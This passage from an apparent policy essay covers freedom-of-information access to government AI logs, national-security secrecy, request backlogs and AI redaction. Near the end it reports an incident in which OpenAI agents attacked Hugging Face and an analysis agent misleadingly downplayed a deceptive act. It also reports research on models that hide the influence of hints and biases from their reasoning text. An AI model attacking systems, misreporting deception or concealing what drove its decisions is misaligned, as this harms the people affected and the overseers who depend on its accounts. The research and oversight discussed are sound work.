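| Test results | See how often the system fails, and for whom | Low for copying, but bad results can cost the vendor sales |

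Vendors need to protect a model's weights more than anything else about it, and requesters have the least need to see them. Disputes over weights will rarely arise in the United States, because an agency that uses a model over the internet never obtains the weights and so has no record of them to release. A requester who wants to test the model could often do so through the vendor's public service if the agency tells her the exact version and settings.

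The agency's own system instructions are the closest equivalent to BOSCO's source code. They are in plain English, so an applicant can read them without hiring a programmer. The agency did not obtain them from anyone, so the exemption for business information should not apply. But they are a less reliable guide to what the system did than source code, which a computer executes exactly as written. A model may apply an instruction wrongly or not at all, so an instruction to favor households with children doesn't prove that the ranking favored them.

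That is why requesters also need test results. Suppose the housing agency ran 200 old applications through the system before buying it and compared the results with its staff's rankings. The test might show that the system did badly on applications in Spanish, which nobody could have learned from the weights or the instructions. In 2019, Spain's Transparency Council kept BOSCO's code secret to protect intellectual property, but ordered the release of its test results in the same decision.

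The American exemption treats test results differently depending on who produced them. If the vendor ran the tests and supplied the results in confidence, the agency may be able to withhold them under *Argus Leader*. If the agency ran the tests itself, the results are mostly its own information, although it might have to remove details that reveal something confidential about the product. Agencies should therefore do their own testing, which they ought to do anyway before using a system to rank people who need their roofs repaired.

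## National security secrecy

In the BOSCO case, the Spanish judges examined a general warning about the danger of revealing source code and found it too broad. Judges are much less willing to question a military or intelligence agency's claim that disclosure would endanger the country. These agencies also use a lot of AI. According to Military Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a June 2026 court filing that users of Maven, a military targeting and intelligence system, process nearly two billion tokens (fragments of words) a day on the top-secret network. He put this at up to six million pages of text.

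### How classification works in the United States

FOIA's first exemption covers information that officials have properly classified under an executive order. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows an authorized official to classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if it belongs to one of eight categories and the official can describe the damage they reasonably expect from disclosure. The categories include military operations, intelligence methods, and the capabilities of systems that matter to national security. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected damage is neither serious nor exceptionally grave, Secret if it is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave.

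Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or mistakes, or to save anyone from embarrassment. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified, but that rule doesn't give anyone a right to sue.

Staff without the authority to make original classification decisions can still produce a classified document by summarizing one. They must carry over the source's markings, and a summary of several sources takes the latest declassification date among them. A chatbot's summary of forty reports could therefore stay secret for 25 years because of one report. Staff should mark the secret and unclassified portions separately, and whoever applies the markings must identify themselves. It is unclear who must do this when an AI agent writes the summary and passes it to another program. Cautious agencies will probably treat everything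 on a secret network as secret.

If a requester sues over classified records, the judge reviews the agency's decision afresh but gives "appropriate deference" to the executive's expertise, according to the Department of Justice's 2009 guide to FOIA. In practice, judges usually accept a sworn statement from the agency if it is detailed and plausible and nothing contradicts it. Requesters can rarely contradict it because they haven't seen the documents. This deference makes sense when the question is what a foreign spy service could learn from a document, but less sense when the agency is describing an AI system that its own officials may not understand.

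### Absolute and qualified exemptions in Britain

In Britain, a secrecy marking does not by itself exempt a document from disclosure. Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that comes from or relates to MI5, MI6, GCHQ or another listed security body. This exemption is absolute, so an authority does not have to show harm or consider the public interest. The intelligence agencies are outside the Act.

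Section 24 exempts other information when safeguarding national security requires it, and section 26 exempts information whose release would be likely to harm defense. Both exemptions are qualified, so the authority may withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A minister can certify that section 24 applies, and a tribunal can overturn the certificate only if the minister had no reasonable grounds for issuing it.

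The origin of an AI record can therefore matter more than its contents. If GCHQ sends a ministry an AI-written summary of newspaper articles, the ministry can withhold it without weighing the harms and benefits of release. But if defense officials ask a chatbot to compare bids for army boots, they would need to explain how releasing the answer could cause harm before they could withhold it.

### Refusals to confirm or deny

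Sometimes an agency refuses even to say whether a record exists. Americans call this a Glomar response, after a ship the CIA used in the 1970s to raise part of a Soviet submarine. The British exemptions also allow such refusals.

Suppose a journalist asks the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, whether its analysts used a particular model to read a particular government's emails. Either a yes or a no would help that government judge whether its emails were secure. The NSA must also refuse to answer when it has no such records, because otherwise people would take each refusal as a yes.

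FOIA also has a few narrow exclusions, such as one for some FBI foreign intelligence records whose existence is classified. The Department of Justice distinguishes these from Glomar responses, in which the agency openly declines to answer. With an exclusion, the agency may reply as if the records did not exist, so the requester cannot tell that it has withheld anything.

A Glomar response fails if the government has already officially acknowledged that the records exist. The Pentagon advertises its chatbots, so it can hardly refuse to confirm that its staff use them. But courts read such acknowledgments narrowly, so a public statement that officers use a chatbot doesn't oblige the Pentagon to confirm that a log exists for a given operation.

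### Logs that are harmless one line at a time

Under the American classification order, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that deserves secrecy and that no single item reveals. The mosaic theory goes further and lets an agency withhold an unclassified record because someone could combine it with information that is already public. In an example from Department of Justice training slides, an official named Faisal is processing a request for logs of tracking numbers that include dates and abbreviated locations. Neither the individual numbers nor the whole log is secret, but Faisal realizes that they could provide the missing information to someone who wants to do harm.

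This argument applies well to AI logs. Suppose a supply officer asks a chatbot which malaria tablets to order, and an engineer on the same base asks about the depth of a harbor. Neither question is secret, but together, with names, units and times attached, they might show where a force is going next. A foreign intelligence service could use a language model to search the logs for such patterns.

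In July 2026 the Pentagon accidentally showed how much one prompt can reveal. To promote its AI tools, it posted a photo of a naval officer's screen showing a request for help building an agent to "create a war". An unnamed official explained that WAR stood for "Weekly Action Report", according to IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Under Fire After US Defence Department Caught Asking AI Chatbot* (2026). The photo also revealed the officer's full name and unit. But the Pentagon had chosen to publish the photo, and the damage seems to have been mostly ridicule, which is not a ground for classification.

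The mosaic theory has no obvious limit, since any fact could reveal something when combined with others. A longer log makes the argument easier to raise and harder for a judge to test. But the order still requires an official to describe the damage. The agency should therefore have to explain what the log would help to reveal, and why removing names, units and exact times would not prevent that.

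The order also says that once someone has requested information, officials can classify it only document by document, under the direction of the agency head or another senior official. This is manageable for a dozen memos but nearly impossible for a million chats, so an agency that expects requests has a reason to classify its logs in advance.

### Exclusions in AI rules

Requesters can only describe systems they have heard of, and rules on AI transparency leave out much of the security field. In the United States, most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The White House budget office's memo on the subject, as issued in April 2025, exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from this duty and does not cover AI within national security systems at other agencies.

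A separate presidential memorandum from October 2024 requires security agencies to list their AI systems that have a high impact on rights and safety. In *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) points out that the memorandum does not require agencies to publish these lists, and suggests publishing unclassified summaries. This seems feasible, because the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security already publish similar information about some of their systems.

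Article 2 of the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a government or a company uses them. The Act does apply if the police adopt a military system for ordinary crime, though the public may still not learn of it. Most high-risk systems must be registered in an EU database, but Article 49 puts those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

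The results of government tests can be secret too. In its June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified process, with NSA involvement, for assessing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. Agencies can therefore withhold these results even where the exemption for business information would not apply.

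### The War Horse's lawsuit

On 31 July 2026, The War Horse, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the military, asked the Pentagon for records of how its senior officials use generative AI. The request covers Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, his deputy, the under secretaries and assistant secretaries, the director of the AI office, and key advisers. The newsroom wants to know whether these officials have typed classified or other sensitive information into commercial systems. It sued on 15 September, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026).

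The Fund, which represents the newsroom, calls the Pentagon's conduct a refusal but mentions no exemption. It complains that the Pentagon missed the deadline. The 20 working days, counted from the day of the request, ended on 28 August. A ten-day extension would have moved the deadline to 14 September, the day before the lawsuit. The delay may not mean concealment, since the Pentagon received 77,423 FOIA requests in fiscal 2025 and processed 70,441, according to the Department of War's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. No ruling had been reported as of early November, and the Pentagon could still claim exemptions.

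A security claim would be stronger for some systems than for others. The versions of ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general chatbot platform, are approved for sensitive but unclassified information, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. An official who followed the rules would have typed nothing classified there. If the Pentagon blacked out passages from such a chat as classified, it would come close to confirming that the official broke the rules, because it would normally have to name the exemption beside each deletion. It could try to avoid this by arguing that the chats are classified only as a compilation. Logs from commercial models on the classified networks would be much harder to obtain.

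The ban on using classification to hide misconduct would not help the newsroom much. If an official pasted a real battle plan into a commercial chatbot, the plan would still be secret. But the Pentagon could say how often such incidents happened without revealing any plans.

### Deeks's double black box

In *The Double Black Box*, Deeks (2025) argues that AI makes secret government even harder to oversee. The two black boxes are the secrecy that hides an agency's decisions from the public and the AI system, which the agency's own officials may not understand.

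People with access to secrets, such as agency lawyers, inspectors general, judges and members of Congress, normally check these agencies on the public's behalf. Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thinks AI makes their work harder. As Patel recounts the argument, a government lawyer judging whether an operation is legal may be unable to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Members of Congress may not know that an AI tool produced an important intelligence report, or what part an autonomous system played in civilian deaths, so they may not know what to investigate.

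*Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), a summary of a lecture by Deeks, reports that she also expects AI to give agencies a second excuse for not explaining themselves. An agency can say both that its reasons are classified and that nobody can explain what the model did.

This is persuasive as a description of how oversight works now, but the second box could be less opaque to people with clearance. An inspector with the full log and the same model could rerun a case a hundred times with small changes, which she could not do with a general's decision. This would only work if the agency kept the log and the model, and gave her the time and expertise to use them. The public would benefit only if she could publish what she found.

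The government's case for secrecy is strongest for operational logs. A prompt can show what an analyst wants to know, and an output can reveal which conversations her agency has intercepted. If an enemy learned which signs a targeting system looks for, he could hide or fake them, and he might use the system's error rates to decide where to start.

The case for secrecy is weaker for general facts about AI use, because the government releases these when it wants to. In the June filing, Stanley also disclosed that US forces had used Grok to help deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days of combat in Iran. He was supporting the government's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over pollution from a Mississippi gas plant that supplies power to the data centers of Grok's developer, xAI. A FOIA request for the same figures would probably still be unanswered. Military Times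 notes that Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok. That information might help an enemy, but without it the public cannot tell whether Grok was used well.

### Substitutes for public access

If the public cannot see a record, someone else may be able to check it. The main substitutes for public access differ in who can see the record and how much those people can pass on.

| Substitute | Who sees what | What the public learns |
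|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee | Members and cleared staff see what the executive reports to them or what they manage to demand | Whatever comes out in hearings, letters and reports |
| Inspector general | Investigators see records and question staff within their own agency | The findings, if the report is published |
| Cleared reviewers | An expert board or special court sees classified files | Reports or rulings without the secret passages |
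| Delayed declassification | Only people with clearance see the record at first | The record itself, often after ten to 25 years |
| Aggregate statistics | Agency staff see the individual cases and count them | Totals that the agency has chosen |

Deeks proposes strengthening Congress's role with a law modeled on the rules for covert action. It would require the president to approve high-risk uses of AI and the executive to report them to Congress. Patel doubts that this model fits, because it assumes separate events, while an AI system on a battlefield may run around the clock. Congress would have to define which decisions or incidents it wants to hear about, and its members may lack the expertise to judge them.

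For now, legislators often have to ask for information about the government's use of AI. In September 2026, Democrats wrote to defense officials with concerns that weak governance of AI may have led to faulty military operations, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026). Even a full answer may not reach the public. For example, the briefing that Raskin and Garcia requested on Trump's chatbot use would take place behind closed doors.

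Inspectors general can investigate more thoroughly, but their reports may stay secret. The NSA's and the Pentagon's inspectors general finished a joint evaluation of the NSA's use of AI in October 2022, but it was still unpublished when the ACLU (2024) requested it in March 2024. The ACLU sued for this report and other studies a month later, and the case was still open at the time of the status reports described in Mealey's *Parties*. By contrast, the Pentagon's inspector general released a report on Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal, according to American Oversight (2025), a campaign group that was suing him for other records. Hegseth had earlier called the inspector general process "weaponized" and ordered changes to it, according to the group, so inspectors are not guaranteed independence from the people they investigate.

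Reviewers with security clearances offer the best precedent for informing the public. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves some kinds of surveillance in secret, but Congress has required the executive to review the court's most significant opinions for release. Patel writes that the public has learned from the redacted opinions how certain programs worked and whether agencies obeyed the rules. She would require the same review for opinions on AI. Deeks also suggests an expert board, perhaps modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has access to classified information and has published a report on facial recognition at airports. Patel thinks such a board would need a much larger budget and a much broader mandate than the existing one.

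Delayed declassification, unlike the other substitutes, eventually gives the public the record itself. Under the American order, officials who cannot set an earlier declassification date must normally set it ten years away, or up to 25 years if the information is more sensitive. A log from June 2026 might therefore become public in 2036 or 2051. Historians could then read it, but the model that produced it might no longer exist. The order also lets officials tie the date to an event, and for many logs the end of the military operation would be a sensible choice.

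Statistics are available sooner, but agencies tend to publish the flattering ones. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, objects that the Pentagon cited only the amount of use as evidence of success when it announced new AI contracts. The Pentagon reported more than 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents, but these figures don't measure whether the answers were right.

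An agency can also change what it counts. Harper (2026), who writes about government secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that the Pentagon stopped adding new casualties to its Iran war database and put them in another, called "Overseas Operations". It would be more useful to know how often officers rejected targets an AI system recommended, how long they spent on each target, and how many strikes hit the wrong place. If the Pentagon published these figures as yearly totals under fixed definitions, an enemy would learn little from them about any particular operation.

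## The volume of logged activity

An agency with nothing to hide may still take years to release a log, because somebody has to read it first. US agencies were falling behind on ordinary records before AI agents began to produce long logs. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), agencies received 1,707,197 FOIA requests in fiscal 2025, 13.7% more than the year before and more than twice as many as in 2015. At the end of the year, 339,671 requests were past the legal deadline, up 27%. The number of full-time FOIA staff fell from 5,628 to 4,823, leaving about 354 new requests per staff member, compared with 267 a year earlier and 173 in 2015.

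The system cost about $661 million, or roughly $400 for each request agencies processed, and fees from requesters covered less than half a percent of that. Appeals rose by about 60%, and the backlog of appeals more than doubled.

Staff cuts seem to explain part of the growing backlog. The federal FOIA ombudsman, OGIS, compared 25 large agencies in *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The housing department lost a third of its FOIA staff and its backlog grew by half. The Education Department lost more than half of its FOIA staff and its backlog grew by 84%. The Small Business Administration increased its FOIA staff by half and cut its backlog by 73%. The Treasury was an exception, as it lost 39% of its FOIA staff and its backlog barely changed.

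### AI-written requests

Chatbots have also made it much easier to ask for records. Britain's information regulator, the ICO, said in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (May 2026) that staff who handle requests were seeing more of them, and more complicated ones. The guidance itself describes requests that ask for more than the requester wants or cite rulings that do not exist, and long follow-up emails that take staff time to understand. Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests in 2025-26 and noted a rise in appeals that looked AI-generated and made inaccurate technical claims, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

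Most of this evidence is testimony, and the numbers behind it are less dramatic. Transport for London's record was only 5% above its previous peak. The American figures do not show how many requests people wrote with AI, and more than half of last year's increase came from the Department of Homeland Security, which gets many requests from immigrants seeking their own files. Federal requests had also risen by 11% in fiscal 2022, which ended two months before ChatGPT came out.

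In small towns, the extra requests can come from companies as well as from people using chatbots. VTDigger reports that in Colchester, Vermont, most requests come from outside the town, and that officials spend more and more time on companies that collect and sell public information. MIT Technology Review's *AI is straining America's open records systems* describes start-ups mining public data for AI products and citizens using chatbots to file more requests. One of its examples is the clerk of Panton, Vermont, population 660, who also wrote the budget and ran the elections.

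The British civic technology group mySociety describes another cause in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026). Chatbots encourage everyone to act alone, whereas earlier civic websites helped people share the results of their work. If a hundred tenants each ask a chatbot to get the same inspection report, the agency may receive a hundred differently worded requests for it.

AI agents have started to file requests too. In September 2026 Anthropic told Virginia's education department that its agents had filed three of the requests on the department's portal, according to WVTF's *Anthropic AI agents submitted records requests to Virginia’s education department* (2026). The department fulfilled none of the three. It already asks people it cannot verify for photo ID, and says it will soon ask everyone. Asking everyone seems excessive, since the department says false requests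 are easy to spot by their generic names and fake addresses, and some people will not send a copy of their passport to a government office they are investigating. The ICO takes a milder approach, referring authorities that suspect a bot to the ordinary rules for a valid request, which include giving a real name.

### Limits on burdensome requests

Under section 12 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act, an authority may refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600 for central government or £450 for most other bodies. The regulations value staff time at £25 an hour, so the limits amount to 24 and 18 hours. An authority may count the time needed to establish whether it holds the information and to locate, retrieve and extract it, but not the time its staff spend reading the material for exemptions or blacking out passages. An authority that refuses on cost must help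 the requester narrow the request, and the ICO recommends this for broad AI-written requests in particular.

Section 14 lets an authority refuse vexatious or repeated requests. This can include a polite request that would be excessively burdensome in ways that section 12 doesn't count. The ICO's other examples include using AI to ask repeatedly for much the same information, to disrupt an authority's work, or to send many related requests as part of a campaign.

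FOIA has no fixed limit of this kind. Agencies can take extra time, charge some requesters for the search and ask for narrower requests, and courts have excused agencies from unreasonably burdensome searches. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, some American states are responding to the load with higher fees or longer extensions, which often reduce transparency. Higher fees are a poor way to filter requests, because a company that sells public data can treat them as a business expense, while a tenant who wants one inspection report may give up.

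### How long it would take to read the housing agency's log

Suppose the housing agency has kept a full log of what its AI agent did with the 600 grant applications, and a newspaper requests all of it. The reading time in hours is the number of words in the log divided by the number of words a person reads in an hour. The number of words in the log is the number of cases, times the agents on each case, times the steps each agent takes per case, times the words each step adds.

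All the values below are assumptions except the 600 cases, which come from the example. Each row shows the effect of changing one value while the rest stay at their central values.

| Assumption | Central value | Plausible range | Reading time over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents working on each case | 1 | 1 to 4 | 240 to 960 hours |
| Steps per agent in each case | 20 | 5 to 200 | 60 to 2,400 hours |
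| New words per step | 300 | 100 to 1,500 | 80 to 1,200 hours |
| Cases per year | 600 | 300 to 1,200 | 120 to 480 hours |
| Words read per minute | 250 | 400 to 100 | 150 to 600 hours |

With the central values, the log contains 3.6 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks, to read it once, not counting time for redaction.

Doubling the number of agents, steps, words or cases doubles the time, but the number of steps matters most because it is the most uncertain. An agent that looks up an address and a benefits record might need five steps. One that opens every attachment, retries failed queries and checks its own scores might need two hundred. The number of steps will probably grow as agencies give agents longer tasks.

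How the agency stores the log matters almost as much. At each step, agent software typically sends the model everything that has happened in the case so far. If the log saves each of these messages in full, it will contain 300 words for the first step, 600 for the second, and 6,000 for the twentieth. The total is 63,000 words per case instead of 6,000, and the whole log would take 2,520 hours to read. The agency can avoid this by saving each new passage only once, and it should specify this when it buys the system.

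None of this is a reason to refuse the applicant who came 212th. Her own case takes 24 minutes to read.

Exporting the log might take ten minutes, so the agency could not use the British cost limit to refuse the newspaper's request. The 240 hours of reading for exemptions would cost £6,000 at the official rate, but they do not count toward the limit. To avoid that work, the agency would have to call the request vexatious because of the burden, or persuade the newspaper to accept fewer cases.

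### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Some public databases are far larger than anything the housing agency could produce, and people can use them because they don't have to read every line. The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to send a statement of reasons to a public database when they remove or restrict something. The European Commission reported in early September 2026 that platforms had submitted 3,804,771,378 statements in 180 days, about 21 million a day. Anyone can search and download them almost in real time.

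Each statement records what the platform restricted, on what ground, and how. A user could find out from this data how often a platform removes posts as hate speech, or how much of its moderation it automates. But the raw counts are misleading because, according to *EU DSA*, a website that recalculates the data by month, a few marketplaces dominate the totals. Google Shopping alone reports hundreds of millions of delisted products a month. There are so many shopping entries that anyone studying political speech has to remove them first. The EU's own daily files come to about four terabytes, so the site offers only a compact version.

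The platforms fill in the statements themselves, and the public usually cannot see the removed post, so readers cannot tell from a statement whether the decision was right. Academic audits of the database's early data found inconsistent entries. Researchers can compare the database with the transparency reports that platforms must also publish regularly.

Appeals offer another check on the recorded reasons. According to Commission figures from February 2026, relayed in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally over two years. Platforms therefore reversed tens of millions of decisions for which they had recorded reasons, but 30% is not the error rate for all moderation, because people are more likely to appeal decisions that look wrong.

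### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The United States has an even larger record, though the public cannot search it. The Consolidated Audit Trail follows orders for American stocks and options from when a customer places them until a broker cancels or executes them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the stock exchanges and the brokers' own regulatory body to build it in 2012, after the "flash crash" of May 2010 showed how long regulators took to reconstruct one afternoon's trading. It records hundreds of billions of events on a typical day, and in the mid-2020s it cost more than $200 million a year.

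Regulators can use a system that collects brokers' order records to trace a suspicious trade back to the customer, or to see which orders came just before a sudden fall in prices. This works because every broker reports in the same format and the system links the entries about one order, even when the order passes through several firms. An AI agent's log needs the same kind of links between its prompts and its database queries.

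Critics of the audit trail object to its cost and to the danger of storing so much information on private investors in one place. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to include most individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth in the data they report to the trail. A record of every AI decision about welfare or housing would raise similar and probably stronger worries.

### METR's review of the OpenAI agents

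Reading free text is much harder. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in the days around their attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outside reviewers, two from the evaluation organization METR and one from Redwood Research, examine the material. They describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

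Three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Besides the messages, they had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning text. They could not read all of this themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable." The review used roughly $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided free. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the access was used for experiments.

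The AI assistance also caused problems. The reviewers had to merge two categories of message because their classifier was especially bad at telling them apart. One analysis agent described a deceptive act so mildly that its summary was misleading. The reviewers had a second agent look again, and it suggested that the first might have exaggerated. Most of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack.

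The first two sets of data had gaps, so the reviewers asked for more. The final set still lacked a small part of the agents' activity, and the reviewers had to reconstruct the timestamps. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the reasoning text in the published report. The reviewers say this removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

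According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title, the reviewers' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or confirm its claims, and they deserve credit for stating these limits plainly. Even a well-funded review with the company's cooperation had to sample, delegate and leave gaps, so a records office with two employees will have to do the same and should design its logs accordingly.

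### Keeping the logs of senior officials

American archivists faced a similar problem with email, and in 2013 the National Archives introduced an approach called Capstone. Agencies permanently keep the email accounts of their most senior officials and delete most others after a set number of years. Nobody has to judge each message, which is a big advantage over the Archives' rules for AI material, under which officials may decide for themselves whether their prompts were records.

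For chatbots, the equivalent would be keeping everything ministers, mayors and agency heads type into them for work. This would be cheap because there are few such people, and it would capture the conversations historians most want.

Seniority is a poor guide to where AI affects decisions. The man who put 1,162 humanities grants through ChatGPT was not a department head, and neither is the official who approves the housing list. AI agents have no rank, so it makes more sense to tie each log to the decision the agent produced, however junior the official who started the run.

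### Samples and structured summaries

If the newspaper asked for a random sample of 60 of the 600 cases, the agency would need 24 hours to read them instead of 240. If the agent had looked up the wrong building in 30 of the 600 cases, the sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. If the error affected only three cases, the chance would fall to about 27%. A sample is therefore likely to reveal common errors but may miss rare ones. It also does little for an applicant who wants to know about her own case. The selection must be random, and an outsider should be able to verify that, because an agency that picks the cases itself will be tempted to choose the ones with the fewest problems.

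A structured summary gives each case one row in a table, with fixed columns and a link to the full log. At the housing agency, one column could hold the address on the application and another the address the agent looked up. Anyone with a spreadsheet could compare the two in seconds and find every wrong building, including the three rare ones, without reading any of the 3.6 million words. Before releasing the table, the agency could replace each address with a unique code, as the ACLU proposed for ICE's identification numbers, and mismatches would still be visible.

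Somebody has to choose a summary's columns in advance, and if nobody thinks to record the address, the table will look complete and readers won't see the error. Ordinary software should copy the address from the database query, because a language model asked to summarize its own work may leave out the mistake or get it wrong. The link to the full log lets a reader check a sample of rows against what happened.

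Of these remedies, a structured summary tested against random samples seems best for decisions that an agent makes in large numbers. Keeping whole accounts makes more sense for senior officials' chats, which cover too many subjects to fit into columns.

### AI search and redaction

The remaining possibility is to have AI read the logs. Route Fifty's *How public records requests could help ‘fight AI with AI’* (2026) says manual review is one of the biggest obstacles to timely answers, and that the problem has grown as requests have come to cover instant messages as well as email. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Artificial intelligence and the new era of government transparency* imagines portals where anyone could request records and AI would find, redact and release them in seconds, for pennies. The ICO is more cautious but also expects AI to help with searches, redaction and plain-English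 replies. In Britain, a search that takes staff 30 hours exceeds the cost limit, but if a tool does it in one hour, the authority can no longer refuse the request on that ground.

American agencies are already adopting these tools. Customs and Border Protection planned to have Google's AI recommend redactions in an estimated 100,000 to 140,000 requests by the end of September 2026, according to Engadget's *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents*, citing the Washington Post. Employees would review the results. The agency's FOIA division also uses a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and can then tag documents as relevant or irrelevant by itself, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security plans to add more AI to FOIA processing*. Homeland Security's public AI inventory describes that program only as a knowledge retrieval system. The health department is testing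 AI for FOIA requests too, according to Robles (2026), in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*.

Critics mainly fear that AI will redact too much. Abigail Kunkler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told FedScoop that agencies already black out too much, so a tool that learns from their past decisions will do the same. More than 600 FOIA specialists have left the federal government since January 2025, and she doubts the rest will have time to check the AI's work carefully. Cody Venzke of the ACLU accepts that AI might help find documents but thinks it isn't ready to decide what to redact, which is a legal question.

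None of these accounts reports a measured error rate for search or redaction, so both the hope and the fear rest on guesses about how well the tools work. But there is good reason to expect errors to favor secrecy. A person whose medical history an agency accidentally releases may find out and complain, while a requester cannot tell whether a blacked-out sentence was harmless. An agency that adjusts its tool in response to complaints will therefore tend to make it redact more. Requesters also don't know about documents the tool failed to find. Howard, a former member of the federal FOIA advisory committee, argues in *AI and FOIA* that an agency should not be able to rely on an inaccurate tool and still claim to have searched effectively.

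Agencies could measure these errors at modest cost. They could run the tool on a few thousand pages that experienced staff have already reviewed, have a second team settle the disagreements, and publish how often the tool missed private details, hid material that should be public, or overlooked relevant documents. Ronald Capaldi proposes something similar in a law journal article. According to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025), he wants audits of the AI agencies use on requests, public explanations of how they use it, and a clearer trade-secret exemption so that contractors' methods do not stay hidden.

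Until such figures exist, it makes sense to trust the tools with some jobs more than others. Software can find a phone number or a Social Security number by its format, and a reviewer can confirm it at a glance. A person should decide whether releasing an official's doubts about a ranking would cause the agency foreseeable harm. The housing agency's log contains many phone numbers and probably very few such doubts, so AI could do much of the tedious work and leave the reviewer to read what the official herself wrote.

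## What a log shows about the reasons for a decision

Most people who request a log want to know why a decision went the way it did. That question covers what the system did, what reasons it gave, and what produced the result. Suppose the applicant who came 212th gets her part of the housing agency's log. The database queries show that the agent looked up the wrong building. The justification beside her score is that her repair is less urgent because the building recently passed an inspection. These entries suggest that the mix-up lost her the grant, but the agent might have scored her just as low without it, because she described her roof in two blunt sentences and other applicants wrote a page.

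With a fixed-rule program such as BOSCO, a reader can answer all three questions from the source code, because it contains the rules that produced the result. A language model has no such rules to read, and it generates its reasons the same way it generates its answer. ChatGPT's one-line rationales for the humanities grants therefore may not show why it answered yes.

Tools for examining a model's internals do not solve this yet. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three tools that turn a model's internal activity into words or labeled concepts. A second AI model used them to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the first model's behavior, and it did no better than with the transcript alone. For now, an inspector with full access to a vendor's model would probably learn more by experimenting on it than by examining its internals.

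### Whether reasoning text reveals what influenced the model

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. To test this, they usually ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning text acknowledges the hint. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

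*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the value of reasoning text depends heavily on which model the agency uses. Small differences between rates mean little, because Young found earlier that three ways of judging the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

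A keyword search also found the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that models suppress the acknowledgment, though an answer may be too short to mention everything. Either way, an agency that keeps only the agent's justifications and leaves the reasoning text on the vendor's server may lose much of the evidence.

Planted hints are artificial, and there is disagreement about what they measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that a text can mention a hint that had no influence. This is a fair objection to calling a model "unfaithful", but someone reading a log still needs to know whether the hint influenced the decision, even if leaving it out doesn't count as unfaithful.

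In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on more realistic decisions about job, loan and university applications. An AI model suggested attributes that might sway a decision. For each one, the researchers compared the decisions on two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that attribute. They counted an attribute's influence as hidden if it shifted decisions significantly but the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the two versions received different decisions.

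In a test on 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence gave the applicant a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where this change altered the decision. In one pair, it rejected one version because it considered the ratio of debt to income an insurmountable problem, but approved the other, with the same ratio, because of good credit. Anyone who read only the rejection would have found a sensible financial reason. Two of Google's Gemma models favored applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. These effects are small and the models date from 2025, but nobody would have found the effects by reading the logs.

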